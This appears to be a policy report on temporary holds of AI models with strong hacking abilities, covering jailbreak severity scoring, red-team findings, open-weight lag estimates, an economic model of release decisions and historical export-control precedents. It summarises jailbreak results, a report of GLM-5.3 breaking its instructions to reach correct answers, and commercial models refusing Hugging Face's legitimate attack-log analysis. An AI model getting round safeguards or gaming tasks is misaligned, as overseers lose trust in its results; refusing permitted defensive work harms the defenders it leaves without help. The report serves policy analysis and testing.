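| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works for | It works on a single flaw | It works on many |
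| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain gets level 0, whatever its other scores would be. Otherwise, the total of its scores sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise if, for example, the developer has no quick remedy or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

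Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with the software flaw Log4Shell. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell could have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

### Whether the scale could end a hold

A hold could end once the developer had dealt with every known jailbreak above a chosen severity level. Developers can meet that condition, and others can check that they have if they know the jailbreak technique and the scoring rules. The scale would also give the developer and officials a specific score to argue about. CNAS wrote during the June hold that the severity of the Fable 5 jailbreak was still in dispute. The jailbreak would probably have scored zero for capability gain, and therefore level 0, if Anthropic's account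 of what weaker models could do was right. Officials who disagreed would have had to say what the jailbreak added beyond what those models could do.

But the scale has several weaknesses for this purpose. Anthropic designed it for deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak, and it rates individual jailbreaks rather than models. A model that nobody had tested would have no known jailbreaks and would pass. The condition would need to specify how much testing is required first and who must do it.

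A score can also change without any change to the model. Publishing a secret technique raises its discoverability. If other developers release equally capable models, the capability gain falls, and a hold could end even though nobody has fixed the problem. That seems reasonable if the aim is to limit what attackers can do, but it makes the end of the hold depend partly on competitors.

Letting assessors raise a level but not lower it makes sense in an emergency. During a hold, the same rule would favour delay, because an official could keep a model back by deciding that the score underestimated the danger. The scale also does not address who is using the model, which was one of the government's stated concerns in June.

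The scale's value as an exit condition also depends on who scores the jailbreaks. A developer knows its model best but wants a low score. CNAS would have CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess its severity on slightly different axes from the scale's, including whether it still works during a long task that the model carries out on its own. Government assessors would not be grading their own product, but if the government had ordered the hold, it would be judging whether its own reason for the hold still applied.

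Outside researchers have little influence over the current process. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave describes developers who listen to reports but dispute their severity, and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these developers before release, so even testers with good contacts have this problem.

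The idea has developed since July. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, and compared it with CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws. The proposed system covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. The Forum's members could already report jailbreaks to one another under a March 2025 agreement, described in the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. A scale shared by several developers would be harder for any one of them to adjust in its own favour. But in November it was still a proposal, and it came from an organisation whose members make the models.

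### Evidence that would settle the question

For software flaws, the most useful evidence would be the share of serious flaws reported each month that had a patch after 90 days, and the share of users who had installed it. Anthropic's dashboard can separate flaws by severity, but its headline totals mix new reports with old ones, and it does not measure installation. If the share patched within 90 days rose while discovery slowed, a hold tied to patching would become much more practical.

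Outsiders also need to check the numbers. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic had a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret. It now publishes details once the waiting period for a flaw has passed, along with a digital fingerprint for each finding so that anyone can check that the description has not changed since Anthropic recorded it. The security company VulnCheck examined the published records and found patches that appeared to predate Anthropic's reports. In those cases maintainers may already have known about the flaw, so the number of reports can overstate how much new work they face.

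To assess safeguards, independent testers would need to attack different models under the same conditions and repeat the tests as attack methods improve. FAR.AI published such a comparison on 29 July 2026, estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each model for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. The cost of a jailbreak is a practical measure because a standard could set a minimum cost without requiring perfect safeguards. FAR.AI also does work for developers, which is a possible conflict of interest and a reason to want more than one tester.

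Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows that regular testing of new models is possible. It publishes how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In mid-November 2026, its rates for chemical misuse were 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Its safeguard scores cover chemical and biological weapons, but the 2026 holds were mainly about hacking. FAR.AI's July comparison included cyberattacks, but it came out more than a month before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model with a Critical rating for cybersecurity.

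## How soon others reach the same capability

A hold on a single model protects people only while attackers have no *substitute*, meaning another model or tool that does the same job. Other developers usually build one within months, so the hold can stop being useful before anyone finishes the repairs, whether or not it has an end date.

The end comes at different times for different attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, an economic analysis of release decisions, separates two groups:

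- *Sophisticated adversaries*, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model's files, buy access through an intermediary, train a copy on the model's answers or use a comparable foreign model. A hold may delay them only briefly.
- *Opportunistic attackers* use whatever is cheap and easy to get. A hold can delay them until someone offers the public an equivalent with weak safeguards.

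A hold also delays defenders who lack trusted access, and many of them have fewer ways around it than a state does. Safeguards can delay defenders too. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. The models refused requests that contained real attack commands, so the team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it ran on its own machines. Commey warns that this is one case and that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen.

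### Other developers' closed models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in April 2026 on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.

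On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. The models' results on The Last Ones differed by only one attempt in ten, which is too little to show that either model was better.

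OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and AISI's testers quickly found a universal jailbreak for it. An attacker as skilled as the testers could therefore have obtained much of what Anthropic was withholding, though less skilled attackers still faced GPT-5.5's safeguards.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did not stay level on every test. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 in the same report. The newer version also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer can improve a model while withholding it from general release, so a rival that matches the announced version may still be behind.

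In June, Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do what had led to the controls on Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce Fable 5's exploit for one of the flaws.

If this is right, the 18-day hold did not deny attackers anything the reported technique had produced. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, and its announcement did not say how it had prompted the weaker models. The prompting matters because finding a flaw is easier for someone who already knows it is there. The check also covered only the flaws Amazon had reported, so it could not rule out that the same technique would get something more dangerous from Fable 5.

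### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. Once such a model matches a withheld one, the hold does little to keep that capability from people who can run the open-weight model.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is the most detailed measurement of the lag in hacking ability. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and ran them ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated attack. It then matched each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results and compared their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. In the simulated attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4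 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

Safeguards hardly affected these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, refused some tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Price was not an obstacle either. At advertised prices, a long run on the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

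Later estimates use different tests. Barry's October article for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combined results on hacking tests and found GLM-5.3 to be the best open-weight model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag from the length of the tasks that models can finish. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days between a closed model reaching a score and the first open-weight model matching it.

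| Source | Date of estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Long tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon Ergo |

The October figure for hacking is higher than most of AISI's range, but the tests differ, so this does not show that the gap grew. Still, the estimates suggest planning a hold on hacking abilities for months rather than years.

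The case closest to the Mythos hold is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported for Anthropic on 29 September that the model could build complete attacks without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but CAISI had assessed the model on 17 September and ranked it first for hacking among open-weight models.

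GLM-5.3 arrived a little over five months after Mythos Preview, slightly sooner than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic had forecast. Fasano and colleagues say Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start, but maintainers were still far behind on repairs.

Attackers can also use open-weight models to exploit flaws after developers publish a fix but before users receive it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes from this period for Mozilla's Firefox browser, and the model turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

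### Gaps that lasted

In June 2026, Dborin extended the trend on one popular index of general ability and projected that open-source models would catch up with the frontier on 3 December (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, 2026). He doubted the result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka still put Kimi K3.1 Pro three months behind.

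An average lag can also hide tasks that open-weight models cannot yet do. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, to measure how close it came to a working attack. The model did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models and failed at the hardest levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

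Test scores can also make a weaker model look like a better substitute than it is. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete some multi-stage attacks. But Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model broke its instructions in separate tests.

The clearest recent gap is between two generations of OpenAI's models. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described the institute's hardest simulated network. Unlike The Last Ones, that network has strong security controls, and its designers planted no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

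GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An outsider using the public version would have a much harder task. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their defences now.

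Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar jump on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

Sol's general release and the start of Astra's were eight weeks apart, so a gap can open faster than open-weight developers have been closing it. If the 4-to-7-month lag AISI reported for open-weight models in July also applied to Astra, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between early January and early April 2027. AISI warned that its figure might not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat even the jumps of April 2026. AISI had not yet run other companies' models on its hardest network, so a closed rival may already be as good as Astra.

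### The system around the model

An attacker with a suitable model still needs the skill to use it. Professionals connect a model to a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools, divides up the work and checks the results. Riegler and colleagues argue that hacking ability is a property of this whole system. Governments that restrict one model therefore control only part of what makes an attack possible, and may misjudge how much that part contributes.

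One experiment examined how people measure jailbreaks. Five copies of a very small model (1.2 billion parameters) worked together to attack the safeguards of two older models, making 225 attempts on each. An automated judge counted 40% of the attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 as successes, but a human reader found no usable harmful content in any of them. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the reader found such content in 45.8% of attempts. Only one person did the reading, though three automated graders also found GPT-4o much worse. A government that relied on the first automated judge could hold back a model because of jailbreaks that produced no usable harmful content.

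In the other experiment, the same small model searched a short program containing nine planted flaws. The model and a scaffold of conventional security tools together found all nine. Without the hand-built parts, the model pointed to two of the faulty lines and could not trigger any of the flaws.

This result supports both sides. A skilled group can get good results from a weak model, so the natural end of a hold comes sooner. But an amateur gets almost nothing from the same model, so withholding a stronger one still protects against amateurs. The researchers had adjusted the scaffold to this one program over several versions, and they accept that the result does not generalise.

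They also accept that restrictions buy time, but think they do so only against particular attacks on particular products, not against hacking in general. GPT-5.5's results, which came within weeks of Mythos Preview's, support this view, but Astra's results suggest that a large lead can still last for a while.

Riegler and colleagues agree that the typical attacker lacks the expertise to build a good scaffold, but they argue that the restrictions are aimed at states and organised criminals, who have that expertise, and that anyone can copy a scaffold once someone publishes it. This argument is weaker for a hold on general release, which is also meant to keep a powerful tool from amateurs. Some systems also need a lot of computing hardware. A research project called AgentFlow used an open-weight model to find ten unknown flaws in a browser, but ran it on 192 specialised chips for a week.

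Riegler and colleagues call restrictions necessary but not sufficient. They also want whoever builds the scaffold to assess what the complete system can do. They admit that attackers would ignore this duty, so they intend it for companies, testers and officials who rely on the results.

### A model of who a hold delays

Commey's mathematical model compares four choices: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with very few restrictions. The baseline values below are illustrative, not measured.

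| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| λ<sub>S</sub> | Rate at which sophisticated adversaries get a substitute | 0.95 a year, or 12.6 months on average |
| λ<sub>D</sub> | Rate at which ordinary defenders get a substitute | 0.70 a year, or 17 months on average |
| μ | Rate at which selected defenders turn early access into working protection | 2.5 a year, or 4.8 months on average |
| τ | Length of the defender-first period | Up to 2 years |
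| m<sub>O</sub> | Continuing harm from opportunistic attackers after a minimally restricted release | 0.62 units |
| I | One-time cost of a release that nobody can undo | 0.38 units with safeguards, 0.52 without |

If λ<sub>S</sub> is greater than λ<sub>D</sub>, a hold gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over ordinary defenders, because the adversaries get around it sooner on average. The hold may still prevent a lot of harm, so this advantage alone does not justify release.

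In a simplified version of the model, Commey derives the point at which withholding stops being the better choice. Let θ be the net benefit of withholding if adversaries could never get a substitute, divided by the harm they would do if they had one from the start. Let ρ be the discount rate, which sets how much less later years count. If θ is between 0 and 1, withholding beats broad release when

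λ<sub>S</sub> < ρ × θ ÷ (1 − θ).

With Commey's ρ of 0.35 and an invented θ of 0.75, the limit is 1.05 a year, so withholding would be better only if adversaries needed more than about 11 months on average to find a substitute. If θ is above 1, for example because amateurs would do great damage, withholding is better however quickly adversaries find one.

Opportunistic attackers matter so much because they gain the most from release. At the baseline rates, a sophisticated adversary has a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year even if the model is not released, while an opportunistic attacker has almost no chance. Release therefore gives the opportunistic attacker nearly the full benefit of the model.

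Commey tested 2,048 combinations of values. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first period in 31.3% and controlled access in 18.3%. Controlled access came out best in 2.5% of cases where opportunistic misuse was lowest and in 38.2% where it was highest. Faster substitution by sophisticated adversaries had a smaller effect, reducing controlled access's share from 25.3% to 12.9%. These shares are not probabilities, and they changed a lot when Commey widened or narrowed the ranges of values.

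The model also treats access for a few vetted users and access through a developer's own servers as the same policy, so it cannot be used to compare the 2026 hold on Mythos Preview with the general release of Fable 5.

### A worked defender-first period

Early access helps only if defenders put protection in place before adversaries get a substitute and before the public release. In Commey's model, the chance of this is

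μ ÷ (μ + λ<sub>S</sub>) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ<sub>S</sub>)τ</sup>).

Suppose defenders need two years on average, so μ is 0.5, and adversaries need three months, so λ<sub>S</sub> is 4. The defender-first period lasts one year.

1. The first part is 0.5 ÷ 4.5, or 0.111. This is the chance that defenders finish before adversaries if the period never ends.
2. The second part is 1 − e<sup>−4.5</sup>, or 0.989. This allows for the one-year limit.
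3. Multiplying them gives 0.110, or an 11% chance of a useful head start.

The first row below is Commey's example, and the others apply the same formula.

| Defenders need, on average | Adversaries need, on average | Defender-first period | Chance of a useful head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 11.0% |
| 2 years | 3 months | No end | 11.1% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 1 year | 50% |
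| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 1 year | 70% |

Extending the hold indefinitely raises the chance by a tenth of a percentage point, while faster repairs raise it to 50%. Funding maintainers could therefore do more good than adding months to a hold like the one on Mythos Preview.

Commey proposes tying a defender-first period, in which defenders get access before others, to milestones. Suitable milestones include tested patches, the number of systems protected, the open-source components covered and help for organisations that could not otherwise produce a fix. A developer would have to show that early access was improving protection, because otherwise the period could just give a few organisations a privilege.

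### What a reviewer would need to know

Commey lists the minimum evidence that each kind of decision-maker should collect. The table shortens the list.

| Who decides | Evidence to collect | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Substitutes open to each type of attacker, users whom release would newly enable, effects of harmful retraining, worst cases | Controlled access, early access for some, or release of the weights |
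| Cloud or model provider | Users who evade account checks, emergency work refused by mistake, customers who switch to substitutes | Identity checks, usage limits, monitoring, emergency access |
| Business customer | Total cost, where data goes, risk of changes by the supplier, in-house security skills | Whether to use a hosted model, run its own or combine them |
| Security and open-source community | Time from access to a tested patch, maintainers covered, speed of installation, help that leaks to attackers | Number of recipients, length of secrecy, money for patches |
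| Regulator or standards body | Substitutes worldwide, market concentration, incidents, ability to enforce rules abroad | Testing and reporting duties, liability, security standards |

Much of this evidence does not exist yet, including any measurement of how long sophisticated adversaries take to get a substitute. The time between two models' release dates is a poor estimate, because a state may steal a model before an equivalent comes out, while a small criminal group may lack the computers to run a large one. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run its Kimi K3 model.

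### Equivalent capability as a reason to end a hold

A developer or government could commit to lifting a restriction once an equivalent model is available elsewhere. Older export controls have a comparable test, called foreign availability. Whoever sets the condition would have to specify the ability being withheld and the attackers of concern, and decide whether a rival model with strong safeguards counts. Testers would have to give both models the same tools. GPT-5.5 could have met a loose version of this condition in April 2026. If only models with weak safeguards counted, the candidate would have been GLM-5.3 in September.

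The condition should apply to a specific ability, not to a developer's newest model. GLM-5.3 may have removed much of the reason for withholding what Mythos Preview could do, but it doesn't justify releasing Astra's strongest hacking abilities. If a hold covers whatever model is newest, each launch renews the hold and the restriction never ends.

The main objection is that this rewards the least careful developer. If one company published a dangerous model without proper safeguards, the holds on other companies' models would end, and those that had spent months on safety would have gained nothing by waiting. Commey explains that a company might do this because an open release can attract users and undercut a competitor, while other people suffer the harm from misuse. The US review framework would not delay such a release, because it excludes open models.

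Continuing the other holds would not undo the careless release, though, and would keep useful tools from defenders. A better response is to end the holds but keep the safeguards. Anthropic could offer a capability to more people while still blocking clear misuse and banning attackers, even if Zhipu does neither. A government could penalise the careless release separately.

A second source can still add to the danger if it is cheaper, easier to use or more reliable than the first. Commey therefore suggests reopening a release decision when new foreign model weights appear, prices fall sharply, someone removes a model's safeguards or developers fail to deploy promised protections. An equivalent model would trigger a prompt review of the hold, and anyone who wanted to continue the hold would have to name the attackers it still delays. An independent tester such as AISI should compare the models,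 because a developer that wants to launch has a reason to exaggerate what its rivals can do.

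## Precedents in encryption, patents, satellite navigation and imagery

The US government restricted dual-use technologies long before 2026, often with a time limit. Some of these controls ended early, and others outlived their limits by decades. The government stopped degrading civilian GPS signals about six years before its deadline, but it has repeatedly renewed thousands of one-year patent secrecy orders. How long each control lasted depended on who had to act when the time limit expired and whether anyone outside government was pressing to end it.

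### Encryption exports, 1996 to 2000

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as many guesses to find as a 40-bit one. In the early 1990s the United States controlled the export of strong encryption as a munition, because foreign governments and criminals could use it to hide their messages.

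On 1 October 1996 the Clinton administration announced that it would temporarily relax export controls on encryption. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys for "up to two years", according to Cipher (1996), a computer security newsletter. After that, they could export such products only if the products supported *key recovery*, which lets officials with legal authority read encrypted data without the user's help or knowledge.

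The detailed rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), took effect on 30 December. The bureau was the Commerce Department agency now called BIS. A manufacturer that wanted to export a 56-bit product without key recovery had to do the following:

1. Submit the product for a one-time review.
2. Submit a business plan showing how it would develop, produce or market key-recovery products during the two years.
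3. Renew its permission every six months by meeting the benchmarks in the plan.
4. Stop new exports after 31 December 1998, apart from support and limited extra sales to existing customers.

Unlike most sunset clauses, this one ended a permission rather than a restriction, so the tighter control would have come back if officials had done nothing.

The US government acted on the last possible day, 31 December 1998, when a rule published in its official journal, the Federal Register (1998), took effect. The rule dropped the key-recovery plans and six-month reviews, and let companies keep exporting 56-bit products to all but seven countries after a technical review. It also allowed keys of any length for some customers, including US companies' foreign subsidiaries and, in listed countries, insurers, hospitals and online shops.

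By then a 56-bit limit protected much less than it had in 1996. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had used a machine costing under $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in less than three days. The deadline had made officials review the policy on a known date, and they dropped the condition rather than enforce it.

A larger change came in January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export products with keys of any length to nongovernment customers after a technical review. Widely sold retail products could go to governments too. An exporter could ship 30 days after the bureau received a complete request, unless the bureau told it otherwise. The stated purpose of the review was to classify products and "not to delay or deny a proposed transaction", and exporters could appeal the classification.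 Embargoes on seven countries stayed in place.

This is the closest precedent for the 30 days in Executive Order 14409. The 30 days began when the bureau had a complete request and ended in permission, two points that the 2026 order leaves open. The bureau could still suspend an exporter's eligibility if the exporter had not sent extra information, or if the review was not "proceeding in an appropriate fashion", a phrase an official could have used to justify almost any delay. In practice, the government soon relaxed the waiting requirement further, and later in 2000 it removed the 30 days for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

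Under pressure from software companies, members of Congress and the courts, the government changed how it weighed the harm from strong encryption against online commerce and privacy, though it never announced that strong encryption had become harmless. In May 1999 a federal appeals court held that the controls on encryption source code violated freedom of speech, but it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case.

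### Foreign availability as a reason to lift a control

Companies also complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors with equally good products. US export law had a test for this, called *foreign availability*. A controlled product met the test if a non-US source could supply something of comparable quality in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective. A company could submit evidence, and a finding in its favour normally ended the licence requirement. The president could keep the control on security grounds, but then had to negotiate with the supplying countries and had up to 18 months to succeed.

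In November 1996, encryption companies lost the ability to have export controls lifted by showing that comparable products were available abroad. President Clinton determined that month that encryption exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. According to the Bureau of Export Administration, he added that neither the public nor a court could examine the facts about foreign products without exposing classified information. Exporters therefore also had no way to prove that comparable products were available.

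The exclusion has some merit. A foreign product may have hidden flaws despite its advertised key length, and American encryption spread faster than its rivals because it came inside popular American software. A control can therefore reduce the use of a technology even when substitutes exist, if they are less convenient. But the number of substitutes grew, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The count did not measure quality, and no number of products would have been enough because the government had ruled out the test.

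In the encryption case, a president used one order to cancel a promise to lift restrictions once an equivalent existed elsewhere, and gave reasons that nobody outside the government could check. If a developer or a government makes a similar promise about a hold on an AI model, the case suggests asking who can cancel it.

### Patent secrecy orders

Section 181 of title 35 of the US Code lets the government stop an inventor from publishing or patenting an invention. If an agency decides that disclosure would be "detrimental to national security", the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. The order lasts one year. The agency can renew it for up to another year by giving notice that the national interest still requires it, according to the US patent office's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). The law does not limit the number of renewals.

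The yearly limit had no effect for the first three decades of the law, because orders continue without yearly renewal during a declared national emergency, and President Truman's emergency of 1950 lasted until the late 1970s. Since then, agencies have had to renew their orders each year.

Patent office figures in *Invention Secrecy Activity* show that agencies rarely decline to renew secrecy orders on inventions. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy organisation that has tracked the orders for years, publishes the figures by fiscal year, ending on 30 September.

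| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders rescinded | In force at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

At least 94% of the orders in force in September 2024 were more than a year old, so an agency had renewed each of them at least once. Over the five years, the government imposed 674 orders and rescinded 81. At the 2024 rate of 40 rescissions a year, the government would take about 160 years to rescind the existing orders, even if it imposed no new ones.

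*National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an unsigned web article and a weaker source, gives 6,543 orders in force in 2025, with 102 new and 30 rescinded. These figures are consistent with the 2024 total, but the article cites no source for them and is dated before the year they describe. If they are right, the jump in new orders in 2024 was unusual, though the total kept rising.

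These counts overstate how many people want to publish and cannot, because many orders cover inventions by or for the military. In 2024 the Navy sponsored 168 of the 356 new orders and the Air Force 113. The patent office, which counts orders on private inventors separately, recorded none that year, down from 25 in 2023. Of the new orders, 145 were also of the mildest type, which mainly prevents unlawful exports and lets the owner use the invention in other ways.

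An inventor who objects has little recourse. The inventor can petition the USPTO, which forwards the petition to the defence agency concerned, to rescind the order. The USPTO expects about five such petitions a year. The agencies have not released their current criteria, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018), so an inventor cannot easily argue that an invention no longer meets them. Compensation is possible but hard to obtain. Two inventors, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, sued the Air Force in 2014 and settled the next year for $63,000, according to court papers listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

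A patent secrecy order expires unless the agency renews it, but renewal takes only a notice. Officials also have a reason to renew, because they may be blamed if they let an order lapse and the invention causes harm, and renewing carries no similar risk. This can delay a patent for decades. An inventor applied in 1936 for a patent on a device for encoding messages by hand, and the government did not issue it until 2000.

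Patent secrecy orders have been lifted in large numbers once, after the Second World War, when the patent office rescinded 6,575 wartime orders. The end of the war was a public event that removed the reason for most of them at once, so nobody had to argue for releasing each invention separately. A single event is unlikely to remove the security reasons for restricting AI models in the same way.

### GPS Selective Availability

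The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of US military satellites whose signals tell a receiver where it is. In 1990 the Pentagon began adding errors to the civilian signal, a practice called Selective Availability, to stop an enemy from using GPS to guide weapons. Military receivers could remove the errors, but civilian receivers were accurate only to about 100 metres.

The blurring caused problems for the US military almost immediately. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, the military had too few of its own receivers and gave many soldiers civilian ones, so it switched Selective Availability off for a time. Civilians also found a way around the blurring. A station at a known location can measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard built a network of these stations for ships, so one part of the government was paying to correct errors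 that another part was adding.

In March 1996 a presidential directive stated an intention to end the practice "within a decade", which gave the armed forces time to prepare. Beginning in 2000, the president would decide every year whether to continue it, after hearing from the Secretary of Defense and other officials.

Selective Availability ended in the first year of those reviews. President Clinton announced on 1 May 2000 that the blurring would stop that night, which would let civilian users find their position up to ten times more accurately. He gave two security reasons: threat assessments had found that the change would have minimal impact on national security, and the military had shown that it could deny GPS signals to an enemy in a particular region.

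The second reason is more useful for AI. The government gave up a control on everybody once it had a narrower one for the cases it cared about. Anthropic made a similar trade when it released Fable 5 with classifiers covering its hacking abilities. The yearly review also meant that those who wanted to keep Selective Availability had to justify it, because the directive had already committed the government to ending it. Patent agencies also review their orders every year, but without a commitment to end them.

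In 2007 the US government announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not have the feature that blurred civilian signals. Until then, a president could have turned it back on.

### Satellite imagery

Private companies need a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to operate imaging satellites from the United States. For years NOAA attached conditions to these licences, such as limits on image detail, at the request of the Defense Department and others. Many of these conditions had no end date, and American companies complained that they were not allowed to sell images that foreign competitors were selling.

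A NOAA rule that took effect in July 2020 built foreign availability into the licence. It sorts each satellite system by what its images add to the market:

- *Tier 1* systems produce images that customers can already get from sources outside US control.
- *Tier 2* systems produce images that only other US-licensed companies offer.
- *Tier 3* systems produce something nobody else sells.

Only Tier 3 systems can receive temporary conditions. These last for one year, and NOAA can extend them, normally up to a total of three years. A company with a new kind of satellite therefore knows roughly how long the conditions might last, and they can end sooner if a rival matches its capability.

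In August 2023 NOAA removed dozens of these conditions, including some that limited radar images and pictures of other objects in space. The rule had taken effect about three years earlier, so conditions dating from 2020 had lasted about as long as they normally could. This is what one would expect if conditions are easy to extend up to the limit and hard to extend beyond it. The limit still worked, since some older conditions without one had stayed in licences for many years.

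An earlier imagery control shows how long a restriction can last when foreign availability is the only way to end it. A US law of 1996 barred American companies from selling satellite images of Israel more detailed than those on sale from other commercial sources. The law set no end date. Its condition for allowing sharper images was clear enough, but NOAA decided what others were selling and had no deadline for checking. By 2012 a European company was offering images in which each pixel covered half a metre, but NOAA kept the limit for Israel at two metres until 2020, when it changed the figure to 0.4 metres.

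### Temporary export classifications

BIS uses a temporary category, the 0Y521 series, for technology that it wants to control quickly, before it has agreed a permanent rule with other countries. A classification in the series lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the US government has asked other countries to adopt the same control. To extend it beyond three years, the BIS Under Secretary must find that doing so is in the interest of national security or foreign policy. If BIS neither extends the classification nor moves the item to a permanent category, the item falls into the least restricted class and usually needs no licence.

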